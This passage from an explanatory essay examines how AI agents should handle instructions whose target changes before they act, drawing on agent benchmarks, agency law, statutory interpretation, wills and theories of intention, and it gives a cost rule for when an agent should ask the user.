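NightWatch raised the large model's success on the changing pages from 39.5 to 44.2 percent but left the smaller model's at 34.7 percent. The large model's gain is weak evidence that NightWatch helps, because it amounts to about two tasks out of 49 and success varied by four to five percentage points between runs. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs didn't change. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary fixed-wait method in their own software, it scored 33.3 percent, so the two versions of the baseline differed by more than the gain.

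The test of NightWatch's cancelling step is more informative about binding. Without that step, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed before the click rose from 3.6 to 15.9 percent. But NightWatch can't speed up the main model. If a screen changes faster than the model can produce an action, every restart begins from a view that will be out of date before the agent acts.

*Mind the Gap* tests a more direct remedy, merging the tool that reads with the tool that acts. The August 2025 study covered 66 office, travel and banking tasks and, by manual review, classed 56 as exposed because a later step relied on something an earlier step had read. Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage risky plans reduced the number of exposed plans only from 55 to 53. Merging tools was much more effective at shortening the gap between reading and acting, which fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds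 with all the measures combined.

The combined measures also reduced the share of completed runs counted as vulnerable from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that 55 of the 66 original plans were exposed. The study's automatic detector probably did the counting. It caught 14 percent of exposed plans, which would be about eight of the 55, or 12 percent of all 66 runs. If so, many exposed runs were not counted. The study also counted runs in which a change could have caused an error, so the figures are not rates of actual errors.

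A merged tool that looks up the person on call and sends the message in one step will reach whoever is on call when it runs. At 09:04 it will reach Ben, even if the manager meant Ana. An agent that needs to reach Ana in particular would have to use a different tool.

### Newer models and changes they don't see

*EnvOS* (Kadu and Gopal, 2026) tests what happens when a value the agent has already seen changes before the agent acts. A failure might occur because the change never took effect or the scorer made a mistake. Before running any agent, EnvOS therefore checks that the change occurs, that the task is still solvable and that the scorer can distinguish right from wrong behaviour.

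Their clinic-booking tasks gave these results for Claude Opus 5:

| Help given to the agent | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the source again | 2 of 16 |
| The updated value itself | 15 of 16 |

The model could use the new value once it had it. Without help, it never completed a booking correctly, and a reminder barely helped. With only 16 attempts, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about a fifth, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 2 and 15. Kadu and Gopal also found that whether an agent detected a change depended on the model and the interface, so the results for one model in one clinic shouldn't be generalized to newer models.

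Reminders also did little in the two earlier studies. The sample browser agent ignored its warning, and rewritten instructions removed only two exposed plans. Designers who want an agent to recheck a value should therefore build the check into the software or have the software show the agent the new value.

Agents do better when a change is visible. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as planners for a simulated household robot. Each model chose the robot's steps and saw only images of the results, while fixed software carried out the movements. In 180 of the 870 tasks, something went wrong partway through. In some of these, the object moved, a container closed again or a clean dish became dirty. In the rest, the robot's movement failed, for example when an object slipped from its grip.

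Wei and colleagues paired each of these tasks with a twin in which the event didn't happen. This comparison separates the effect of the event from the difficulty of the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 72.8 percent of the twins and 59.6 percent of the tasks with events. When an event occurred, it recovered in 70.8 percent of cases, while the weakest model recovered in 9.9 percent.

When something moves an apple in these tests, the robot still has to fetch that apple, and no new object starts to fit the description. One task adds an instruction while the robot is working, which changes the robot's orders but not what the original words refer to.

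### When an agent relies on its own notes

An agent may also record what it finds and rely on those notes later. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested whether such notes remain useful after the facts change. They used a simulated file system with four files, each locked or unlocked. The agent had to archive the unlocked log files without touching a locked one. At intervals, the agent was told that a named file's lock had switched, but not whether the file was now locked. It could always work this out from the full history, which stayed in its prompt.

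The test used two small open models, with and without written reasoning before each action. Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with 1.4 to 2.3 percent with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2 percent without reasoning and 3.4 to 4.8 percent with it.

Mouseli and Moayedi then looked at 75 saved situations per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They added an announcement that the file's lock had switched, which made the note wrong. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 situations and Qwen3.5-9B in 17. When the researchers removed the old notes, Qwen3-8B moved it in only 10, so its own notes had made it more likely to act wrongly even though the announcement was in the prompt.

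Throwing notes away is not a good general solution, because correct notes helped. When a file was locked and nothing had changed, keeping a note that it was locked reduced Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 19 to 3 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 10 to 0.

Fresh reasoning made both models respond more to the announcement, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 situations. In all 21, the same file's lock had also switched earlier in the history, so the researchers suspected that the model was confusing the new announcement with an old one. When they labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence and reran the test, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13. Like the version counter that guards against the ABA problem, the labels show that something has happened again.

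Giving the models an accurate table of every file's state didn't help as much as reasoning did. In the clinic test, by contrast, showing Claude Opus 5 the new value was nearly always enough. The models and tasks differ too much to explain the contrast with confidence, but it suggests that some agents need more than correct information when they act. The reasoning also has to be right to protect an agent. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B reasoning taken from a slightly different history, the model acted on it even when its own history contradicted it.

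The locks are another example of a lapsed condition, since the agent has the right file but needs to know whether moving it is still allowed. Notes about a person or an account could go out of date in the same way.

*STALE* (2026) tests longer memories on everyday topics, using 400 scenarios in which new evidence conflicts with something the model learned earlier. Its 1,200 questions check whether a model can tell that the old belief no longer holds, reject a question that assumes it, and use the new fact without being told to. The best model scored 55.2 percent overall. Models often found the newer evidence but did not act on it, so better search alone would not fix this.

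*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.5 corrected its record of where a file belonged. The agent was delivering files to folders over a series of tasks, with instructions to remember each file's destination and look it up again only if there was evidence that it had changed. Before task 7, the correct folder for one file changed without notice. The agent's record was still wrong at task 7. At task 9, it checked again, corrected the folder in its record and left five other correct details unchanged.

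The agent then used the new record for five more deliveries without another lookup, which was efficient and worked because the folder didn't change again. This single illustrative case can't show how often the model repairs its records. But it illustrates a drawback of telling an agent to avoid repeated checks, since the wrong folder stayed in the record until something prompted the agent to look.

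### Wrong targets without any change

Some failures in changing environments may not be caused by the change. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's office tasks, agents often acted on the wrong target even though nothing changed.

The pair also tested methods with a gate between choosing a tool and using it. To send an email, for instance, an agent must first match the recipient to an identifier. The gate allows the action if there is enough support for the match, and otherwise asks the user or holds the action back. These methods removed every wrong-target action, but they completed fewer tasks because they deferred more often.

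The gate would not solve the 09:00 problem, because only one person is on call at any moment. It would approve a message to Ana at 09:01 or to Ben at 09:04 without checking which of them the manager wanted.

SCOPER also gives some indication of how hard it is to pick out an individual object. In one mode, the model names a kind of object and the software chooses which one to use. In another, the model points to the object in an image. Almost half the tasks include several objects of the same kind. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 38.7 percent in the first mode to 29.8 percent in the second, even with three times as many steps. Part of the drop probably comes from having to find objects without a search tool.

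### A message that nobody received, and one for the wrong person

In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected failures from 40 open-source applications in which an agent operates a graphical interface. They confirmed 99 faults from users' reports, then looked for the same faults in the other applications, which gave 335 confirmed failures. In 119 of these, the agent did something wrong with no crash or error to reveal it.

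In one case, a user told UI-TARS-desktop, an application that controls a computer on the user's behalf, to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent typed the text correctly and clicked where it saw the send button. But its own status window covered the button and received the click, so WhatsApp never sent the message. The agent had the button's position right but missed because it didn't check which window would receive the click.

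An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume that something has changed when it hasn't. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in a simulated company in which an agent had to tell several colleagues about their passwords. It wrote to Mike Chen, then tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson. The click failed, and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent carried on as if it had switched conversations, and sent Mark's password information to Mike.

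"The open conversation" referred to Mike throughout, but the agent took it to mean Mark because it expected an action to work. Mike's name was already on the screen, so looking there wasn't enough. The agent also needed to compare that name with the person it meant to write to before sending.

This test dates from July 2025, and newer agents may be more careful. But models in SCOPER are still weak at checking results. When Wei and colleagues told the models whether their last action had worked, success rose by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points. Telling them the true state of every visible object raised it by only 2.1 to 3.6 points.

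### Which answer the tests accept

The designers fixed the right answer to each of these tests in advance. If a browser agent opens the wrong advertisement, they want to know that the changing page caused the error, not an unclear instruction. But this means they have already decided which moment determines what the instruction refers to.

| Test | What changes | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
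| Opening advertisement A | Advertisement B takes its place | Open A |
| Reporting the current share price | The price | Give the price shown when it reports |
| Booking at a clinic | A value the agent has seen | Use the new value |
| SCOPER's container task | Whether the container holds dishes | Follow the rule for what it held at the start |

The container task requires the robot to look inside a container and then leave it closed if it held dishes, or open if it didn't. Even if the robot takes the dishes out, its score depends on what the container held at the start. This is early binding of a condition, whereas the share-price test requires late binding. Both are reasonable, but the agents don't have to choose between them because the designers chose instructions and scoring rules that match.

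In one version of each task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the agent starts with the final information. In another, it starts with an older version and receives a correction partway through, such as a new spending limit or a larger order. Both versions require the same end result, and the paper confirms that a solution based on the old information fails. An agent that always adopts the latest information would therefore be right about every correction, even if it had no idea why the user wanted the task done.

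None of these studies holds the wording and the change fixed while varying whether the user meant the old target or the new one. Suresh Babu and Indukuri come closest. Some of their tasks have one correct target, while others don't contain enough information to identify one, so the agent has to ask. They count acting without asking as unsafe, because the user never specified that target. Their tasks therefore differ in whether the agent can know the target, but not in the time at which the description has to fit.

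A test of that choice could use the 09:00 case. The instruction is the same in every run, and Ben takes over at 09:02. In half the runs, the manager mentions that the report describes an urgent fault, so the right recipient at 09:04 is Ben. In the other half, the manager mentions that the person on call asked for the figures the day before. The records show that this was Ana, so she is still the right recipient at 09:04. An agent that always keeps its first answer would score 50 percent, and so would one that always looks again. To do better, an agent would have to use the manager's reason to choose between Ana and Ben.

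## Choosing which entity to serve, and when to ask

If a description comes to fit something else before an agent acts, the agent can follow one of four broad policies. It can keep the original target, use whatever fits the description when it acts, work out which target the instruction's purpose requires, or stop and ask.

### Four policies

Keeping the original target works best when the user has inspected it. Suppose an editor reads a brochure and tells an agent to "send the newest draft to the printer", and a colleague then saves an unfinished version. The editor approved the earlier draft, so the agent should send that one. This policy also stops anyone who can save a file in the folder from changing what goes to print. It fails when the target matters only because of a role. For example, an alarm meant for the on-call engineer may go to someone who has already gone home.

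Choosing whatever fits the description when the agent acts works best for roles. An alarm for "whoever is on call" should reach the person now on duty, and the sender may not care who that is. The same policy is dangerous with "delete the newest file". If the user gives that instruction to remove a file they just saved by mistake, and a colleague saves a contract before the agent acts, the agent deletes the contract.

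Serving the user's purpose can give a better result than choosing what fit the description when the user spoke or what fits it when the agent acts. Suppose a database became corrupt at 07:30, and at 09:00 a user who doesn't know when the trouble began says, "restore the newest backup". The system made backups at 07:00 and 08:00 and makes another at 09:02. The 08:00 backup was the newest when the user spoke, and the 09:02 backup is the newest when the agent acts, but both contain the corruption, so only the 07:00 backup will give the user a working database.

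However, an agent that serves the purpose of a request has to guess that purpose, and may guess too narrowly. Suppose a manager asks an agent to send a fault report to whoever is on call. The agent decides that the purpose is a quick repair and sends the report to Carla, who knows the system best but is on holiday. The manager did want a quick repair, but also wanted to disturb only people who had agreed to it.

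Asking works best when a mistake would be serious and the evidence favours neither reading. If a user says "pay the supplier's latest invoice" and a second invoice arrives, the second may be a correction or an additional charge, and the user may be the only person who knows which. Asking works poorly when an alarm is urgent and the manager is asleep. The facts can also change again while the agent waits. If the manager replies "Ben" after Ben's shift has ended, the agent has the same problem as before. A better question would be, "Do you want Ana in particular, or whoever is on duty when I send it?"

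### Five cases

In each of these cases, the user gives the instruction at 09:00 and the agent is ready to act at 09:04.

| Instruction and background | Change | Keep the original | Use whatever fits now | Serve the likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Restore the newest backup"; the database became corrupt at 08:30 | A scheduled job backs up the corrupt database | Restores the sound 08:00 backup | Restores the corruption | The 08:00 backup |
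| "Delete the newest file"; the user has just saved one by mistake | A colleague saves a contract | Deletes the mistake | Deletes the contract | The mistaken file |
| "Send this fault report to the on-call engineer" | Ben takes over from Ana | Ana, who is off duty | Ben | Ben, unless Ana is already working on the fault |
| "Book the cheapest flight" | A flight appears that costs £20 less but stops overnight | Books the direct flight | Books the overnight one | Depends on whether the traveller would accept the stop |
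| "Get the current manager's approval, then pay" | Lee approves at 09:01; Mora replaces Lee at 09:02 | Pays on Lee's approval | Asks Mora as well | Pays, if approvals outlast the manager who gave them |

Keeping the original gives the wrong result for the on-call engineer, and using whatever fits now gives the wrong result for the backup and the file. Serving the purpose works best, but only because the table supplies details that a real instruction may leave out. Asking would probably settle all five cases, though it would delay the fault report. It is most useful for the flight, because only the traveller knows whether an overnight stop is worth £20.

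Small changes in the circumstances can reverse these results. If Lee hasn't replied by 09:02, the agent should ask Mora, because Lee no longer has the authority to approve the payment. If the company wants agreement from whoever will manage the budget, the agent needs Mora's approval even if Lee has already approved. And if a faulty scanner keeps saving blank pages and the user wants to delete the last one, the agent should delete whichever file is newest when the scanner stops.

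### Agency law

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. Under this section, an agent may do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. What the agent may do depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives "when the agent determines how to act".

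Under this rule, an agent that learns of the 09:02 handover has to take it into account at 09:04. It must reconsider whether the manager meant Ana or Ben, and the best interpretation may still be Ana.

If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, it should use that meaning. Otherwise it should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and the circumstances it has notice of. In the Restatement, notice includes facts a person has reason to know, so an agent that knows a shift ends at 09:02 and can check the rota in a second would have a weak excuse for not checking.

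The agent infers the principal's objectives partly from the circumstances that created their relationship. So the reason for the 09:00 instruction still matters at 09:04, even if the agent now needs a different recipient to fulfil it.

There are also limits on what an agent may do to serve the purpose. In Open Casebook's example, someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. Similarly, an agent that has to reach the person on call may look at the rota, but it would need clearer authority to change it.

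The context for reading an instruction also includes the agent's fiduciary duty, its legal duty to act loyally for the principal. *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (DeMott, 2014), a chapter by the Restatement's chief drafter, covers this point. A loyal agent can't choose between Ana and Ben based on which delivery would be easier to make or to defend afterwards.

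In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies agency law to AI systems. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and asks when and how often the agent should seek the user's consent. Section 2.02 doesn't set a frequency. Kolt also warns that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. A designer can still adopt the Restatement's standard, but can't assume that the threat of a lawsuit will make the agent follow it.

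### Open incidents at a handover

Paging services have to decide what happens to an incident when the person they paged finishes a shift. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policies and Schedules* gives an example with a primary and a secondary rota. A new incident goes to the person on call on the primary rota. If there is no response after 30 minutes, it goes to the person on the secondary rota, and after another 30 minutes it goes back to the primary.

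Suppose an incident begins at 09:00, when Ana is the primary engineer, and Ben replaces her at 09:02. If nobody responds, the secondary engineer gets the incident at 09:30 and Ben gets it at 10:00, 58 minutes into his shift.

The PagerDuty forum post *Incident handoff at shift change* describes this gap. An incident that arrives at 11:59 goes to a team whose shift ends at noon, and the next team gets no alert. The post considers repeating alerts every 20 minutes, but an incident could still wait 19 minutes, and more frequent repeats would annoy people.

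Once someone acknowledges an incident, PagerDuty stops passing it on, because acknowledgement means a responder is working on it. If Ana acknowledges an incident at 09:01, the handover doesn't move it to Ben, so someone has to reassign it if she goes home.

According to the rival service incident.io's *Async on-call handoff template (copy-paste for Slack, Notion, or Google Docs)*, an alert that the outgoing engineer never acknowledged goes to whoever the escalation path reaches next, who usually knows least about it. Palo Alto Networks' procedure for moving open incidents to the new shift skips anyone who is out of office.

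Acknowledgement is a useful point at which to fix the target. Until someone accepts the incident, it can go to whoever holds the role. After that, reassigning it means the new person has to learn what the first already knows. An agent could follow the same rule by sending the fault report to Ben if Ana hasn't responded, but checking with Ana if she has already started the repair.

### Statutes that refer to other statutes

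One law often refers to another that legislators later amend. American courts traditionally handle this with the reference canon, which Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Canon Aimed at International Organization Immunity* quotes from a 1904 treatise. If a statute refers to a particular provision, it normally adopts that provision as it stood when the statute was enacted. If it refers to the law on a subject in general, it adopts that law as it stands when a question arises.

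The British rule for particular provisions is the reverse. Under section 20(2) of the UK's *Interpretation Act 1978*, a reference to an enactment means the enactment as amended, unless the contrary intention appears. "As amended" doesn't itself specify a time, but section 14 of the *Interpretation and Legislative Reform (Scotland) Act 2010* explicitly covers amendments made before, on or after the day the referring law comes into force.

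Either default can work because people who draft laws can learn the local rule and add words when they want a different result. Users could likewise rely on an agent's default if they knew what it was.

The US Supreme Court considered a harder case in 2019. A 1945 law gave international organisations "the same immunity from suit" as foreign governments enjoy. Foreign governments were then immune even from suits over their commercial activities, but the US government narrowed that immunity from 1952 onward. The majority held that the organisations' immunity had narrowed too, relying mainly on the law's wording and the reference canon.

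Justice Stephen Breyer (2019) disagreed in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, writing that "linguistics does not answer the temporal question" and that judges should look to the law's purpose. He compared the 1945 law with the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives every citizen the same right to enter into contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The purpose of that act was equality, so the right has to change whenever white citizens' rights do. Breyer thought the 1945 law was instead meant to keep promises to bodies such as the United Nations and help them work in the United States. On his reading, "foreign governments" was shorthand for the level of protection those governments had in 1945.

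The comparison shows that nearly identical words can call for early binding in one law and late binding in another. But the majority weren't persuaded, even though they had the history available. An agent with a few seconds and one sentence from its user will sometimes find it just as hard to establish the purpose.

### Gifts that no longer exist

A will may take effect decades after a person signs it. According to *Changes in Property Or Entitlement*, a gift of "my car" usually means whatever car the person owns at death, an example of late binding.

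If the will instead names a particular car or house and the testator has sold it, the gift traditionally fails, which lawyers call ademption. Under the older "identity" theory, courts asked only whether that exact property was still in the estate. Greenleaf Trust's *A Brief History of Ademption Stale Wills* (2025) explains that even money the buyer still owed generally counted as different property, so the beneficiary didn't get it.

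The Uniform Probate Code, a model law for American states, gives more weight to what the testator intended. In the official comment's example, a will leaves someone "my 1984 Ford". The testator sells the Ford, buys another car and later replaces that one. The beneficiary gets the car the testator owns at death. The Maine Legislature's version of the rule, *Nonademption of specific devises*, lets the beneficiary of property that the testator sold claim any part of the price still unpaid.

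Who made the change can matter. A paper from the North Carolina General Assembly describes a state court decision about willed property that someone with power of attorney sold after the testator had become incompetent. The court allowed the beneficiary to have what was left of the proceeds. A testator who sells a house may have changed their mind about the gift, but a sale by someone else is no evidence of that. An agent can reason in the same way. If the manager moves report A to an archive at 09:03, the manager may no longer want it sent, but if a nightly clean-up program moves it, the move is no evidence of what the manager wants.

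Wills can also leave property to a group, as in "to my grandchildren". The gift usually goes to the grandchildren alive at the testator's death, including those born after the testator signed the will. If the will delays payment, for example until a widow dies, later births may add members. The group normally closes when one member becomes entitled to a share, because otherwise nobody could calculate the size of each share. An agent that has to divide a bonus among "everyone on the team" needs a closing time for the same reason.

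### When to reopen a settled choice

An agent that rechecks its target may find a reason to change it, but it can't reconsider everything before every step. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are useful to agents with limited time because they settle questions. Someone who intends to cook pasta on Saturday can plan the shopping without reconsidering what to cook, and can ignore options that don't fit the plan.

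Bratman didn't think that people should keep every intention. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* gives the example of someone who has booked a train and hotel to see a Broadway musical in New York, and then hears that a favourite artist will be playing in Washington. Reconsidering an intention means deciding again whether to keep it, so the traveller can reconsider the trip and still go. Revising an intention means changing it along with everything that depends on it, such as the hotel booking.

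The test for reopening a question has to take less effort than answering it, or the agent might as well deliberate again every time. A test that takes so little effort will sometimes reopen a question needlessly or miss a good reason to reopen it. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when some incompatible option looks valuable enough in a respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort.

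When a target is named by description, an agent can quickly check whether the description still fits the same thing. For example, it can compare the rota's version number in a fraction of a second, go ahead if the number hasn't changed, and otherwise take the time to work out whether the manager would want Ben. The agent can also consider the size of a change, for instance by ignoring a fare that is £2 lower but reconsidering for one that is £200 lower.

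Leask's *GROVE* describes when a planning program should drop an intention, using the example of a rover that collects rocks on Mars. The rover should give up on a rock that turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder. It should also drop its intention to put a rock in the collection bin if the rock has already fallen in by accident. The second case is like a request to "delete the newest file" when the user deletes the mistaken file by hand at 09:02. An agent that looks again at 09:04 will find that another file is now the newest, but it shouldn't delete that file, because the job is already done.

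In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 formal theory of commitment, an agent with a persistent goal believes the goal is not yet achieved, wants it achieved later, and keeps the goal until it believes the goal is achieved or never will be. They also defined a relative version, in which the agent can drop the goal if it stops believing some further condition. In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three commitment strategies, which they called blind, single-minded and open-minded.

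| Strategy | The agent drops an intention when it believes that | If it intends to send the report to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It has succeeded | It keeps trying even if Ana's account no longer exists |
| Single-minded | It has succeeded, or success is no longer possible | It stops if the account is gone, but not because of the handover |
| Open-minded | It has succeeded, or it no longer has the goal | It stops if it no longer has the goal of getting the report to Ana |
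| Relative to q | It has succeeded, success is impossible, or q is false | It depends on what q is |

If q is "Ana is on call", the handover releases the agent from its intention to send the report to Ana. It still has the broader intention to send the report to whoever is on call, so it can look up Ben. If q is "the manager wants Ana to have the report", the handover alone doesn't release the agent from its intention to send it to her. These theories don't determine which condition applies, but they do show that the agent has to store its reason for choosing Ana along with her account number.

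### When to ask

Suppose an agent has two readings of an instruction and estimates the probability of the likelier one as p. Serving the wrong entity costs c, and asking costs q, which from here on stands for this cost and not for a condition. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, its expected cost is (1 − p)c. If it asks and gets a correct answer, its cost is q. It should therefore ask when:

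(1 − p)c > q

Suppose p is 0.8 and asking takes 3 minutes of people's time.

| Cost of serving the wrong entity | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes | 3 minutes | Ask |
| 5 minutes | 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute | 3 minutes | Act |

The two choices take the same expected time when c is 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15 minutes. By the same rule, the agent should ask when p is below 1 − q/c. This threshold is 0.94 for a 50-minute mistake and 0.4 for a 5-minute one. Asking is never worthwhile for a 5-minute mistake when there are two readings, because the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5.

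The agent needs this calculation only if the readings pick out different things. If Ana is still on call at 09:04, the agent doesn't need to ask whom the manager meant. It should therefore check the rota before interrupting the manager.

The loss from asking, q, includes any harm that the delay causes. If the manager usually takes 20 minutes to reply and a fault is shutting customers out, q is much more than 3 minutes. If the manager answers wrongly with probability e, the expected loss from asking is q + ec, so the agent should ask only when (1 − p − e)c exceeds q. When e is 0.05 and c is 50 minutes, (1 − p − e)c is 7.5 minutes instead of 10, which still favours asking if q is 3 minutes.

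One of the two possible mistakes may do more harm than the other. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the user wants file B deleted and a 20 percent chance that the user means file A. Deleting B by mistake would take 300 minutes to fix because no other copy exists, while deleting A by mistake would take only 10 because someone could recover it from a backup.

- Deleting B has an expected cost of 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes.
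- Deleting A has an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes.

The agent should ask, because even the lower figure for acting, 8, is more than the figure for asking, 3. The example also shows that the more likely reading isn't always the safer one to act on.

### Actions that can't be undone

An irreversible action usually raises c, so the agent has more reason to ask. Often it can lower c instead of asking. If it moves file B to a recycle bin, undoing a mistake might take 2 minutes rather than 300, and the expected time lost by choosing B falls from 60 minutes to 0.4. The agent can then act without asking and tell the user where the file is. It can also restore a backup to a separate copy of the database, or hold a fare before paying for it. However, it can't undo sending a message once the recipient has read it.

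### Serving both candidates

Sometimes the agent can serve both candidates. If it sends the fault report to both Ana and Ben, the right person gets it under either interpretation, and the other loses perhaps a minute reading it. When a mistake would lose 50 minutes, this is better than acting on one interpretation, which would lose 10 minutes on average, or asking, which would take 3.

But the agent can't do this if the report is confidential, and it makes no sense to book two flights or delete two files. Each recipient may also assume the other is dealing with the fault. PagerDuty warns that notifying too many people can confuse them about who owns an incident. So the message should say that Ben is on duty and that Ana is getting a copy for information.

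### When the user can't be reached

If the user is unavailable, the agent can replace q with the harm from waiting. Suppose the manager is on a two-hour flight. A serious fault can't wait that long, so the agent should send the report to Ben. The agent should leave both files alone, because deleting an unwanted file can usually wait.

A colleague might also be able to tell the agent why the manager wanted the report sent, but the agent would have to be sure that the colleague was allowed to see the report and had authority to decide.

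The agent can also set a deadline, for example by writing, "I'll send this to Ben at 09:10 unless you tell me otherwise." This works if a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse. It isn't a good way to get permission to delete something, because a manager who never saw the message hasn't agreed.

### What if the agent misjudges the probability?

The rule depends on p, which an agent may estimate badly. Suppose a mistake wastes 50 minutes and asking takes 3. An agent that is right in 80 percent of cases but believes it is right in 98 percent expects to lose only 1 minute by acting, so it doesn't ask. It actually loses 10 minutes on average, 7 more than if it had asked. An agent that is right in 98 percent of cases but believes it is right in 80 percent asks unnecessarily, and loses 2 minutes more on average than if it had acted. With these numbers, overconfidence does more damage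 than underconfidence.

An agent that doesn't check the rota until after the handover may not realise that there is a choice, so it in effect treats p as 1. Even an agent that estimates p well may not ask. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a small model usually noticed that information was missing but often failed to ask for it.

This objection weakens the rule but doesn't make it useless. When c is 5 minutes, the agent should act whatever p is. When c is 50 minutes, it only has to determine whether p is above 0.94. When c is 3,000 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.999, and the agent would need thousands of similar cases to justify that much confidence. For such actions, a fixed rule is safer than an estimate. For example, the agent could be required to ask before any permanent deletion if the target has changed.

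Designers could also measure the error in an agent's estimates by having it record each one and checking whether the user later confirms or corrects the choice. Choices the agent gave a 0.8 chance of being right should be right about 80 percent of the time. If only 60 percent are, the designers can make the agent ask sooner.

Making an agent ask about everything isn't a safe alternative. Suresh Babu and Indukuri found that methods which defer more often complete fewer tasks. People who get many trivial questions may also start approving them without reading, which raises e for the questions that matter.

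### Wording that fixes the reading

A user can often remove the problem with a few extra words.

| Instruction | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| "Send report A to Ana." | The particular report and person |
| "Send the report that is newest now, at 09:00, even if someone saves a newer one." | The report at the time of the instruction |
| "Send whichever report is newest when you send it." | The report at the time of action |
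| "Send a link that always opens the newest report." | The report at the time of reading |
| "Send it to Ana if she's still on call. Otherwise ask me." | The person, with a condition and a fallback |

Words such as "now" and "current" are less reliable when no time is specified. Breyer mentions a case about a 1934 law that covered tribes "now under Federal jurisdiction". The Supreme Court decided in 2009 that "now" meant 1934. Someone who reads "get the current manager's approval" could just as reasonably take "current manager" to mean whoever is manager when the approval is given.

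Stating a reason can help more than stating a time. If the instruction is "Send it to whoever is on call, so that someone on duty can fix the fault", the agent knows to choose Ben after the handover. If the rota is empty, it knows to look for someone else who is working and can make the repair.

Users won't add such details to every request, but they could set defaults once. A user might tell an agent to use the current holder of any role, stay with any file the user has opened, and ask before deleting anything, unless told otherwise. Software can also require users to choose when they set up a task, as PagerDuty does by offering either a named user or a schedule as the target.

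### What to record and report

To apply any of these policies, an agent needs more than an identifier. For each description, it should record:

- the user's words and when the user gave them
- what fitted the description, its identifier, and the time of the lookup
- any reason the user gave
- what fitted at the last check before acting
- which reading the agent used, and why
- what it did, and how to undo it.

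If the user's reason is missing, the agent should leave that entry blank rather than invent one, so that a guess isn't later mistaken for something the user said.

GitLab's *Handoffs and Continuity* similarly advises staff ending a shift to tell the next person what changed, when and why, and what to watch for. Its example note lists the software version installed, the time, the problem it was meant to fix, and the measurements to monitor for the next hour.

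An agent's report to the manager can be much shorter than its record. The agent might write, "I sent report B to Ben at 09:04. When you asked, report A was the newest and Ana was on call. I chose Ben because you said the fault was urgent. Ana hasn't received anything." The manager can then forward the report to Ana if the agent chose wrongly.

The agent doesn't need to report every change. If Ana hands over to Ben and takes the shift back before the agent sends anything, the manager probably doesn't need to know. But if a different person or file fits the description when the agent acts, the agent should say so, even if it keeps the original target. If Ben is on call when the agent sends the report to Ana, a manager who hears only that the agent "sent the report to the on-call engineer" may assume that Ben has it.
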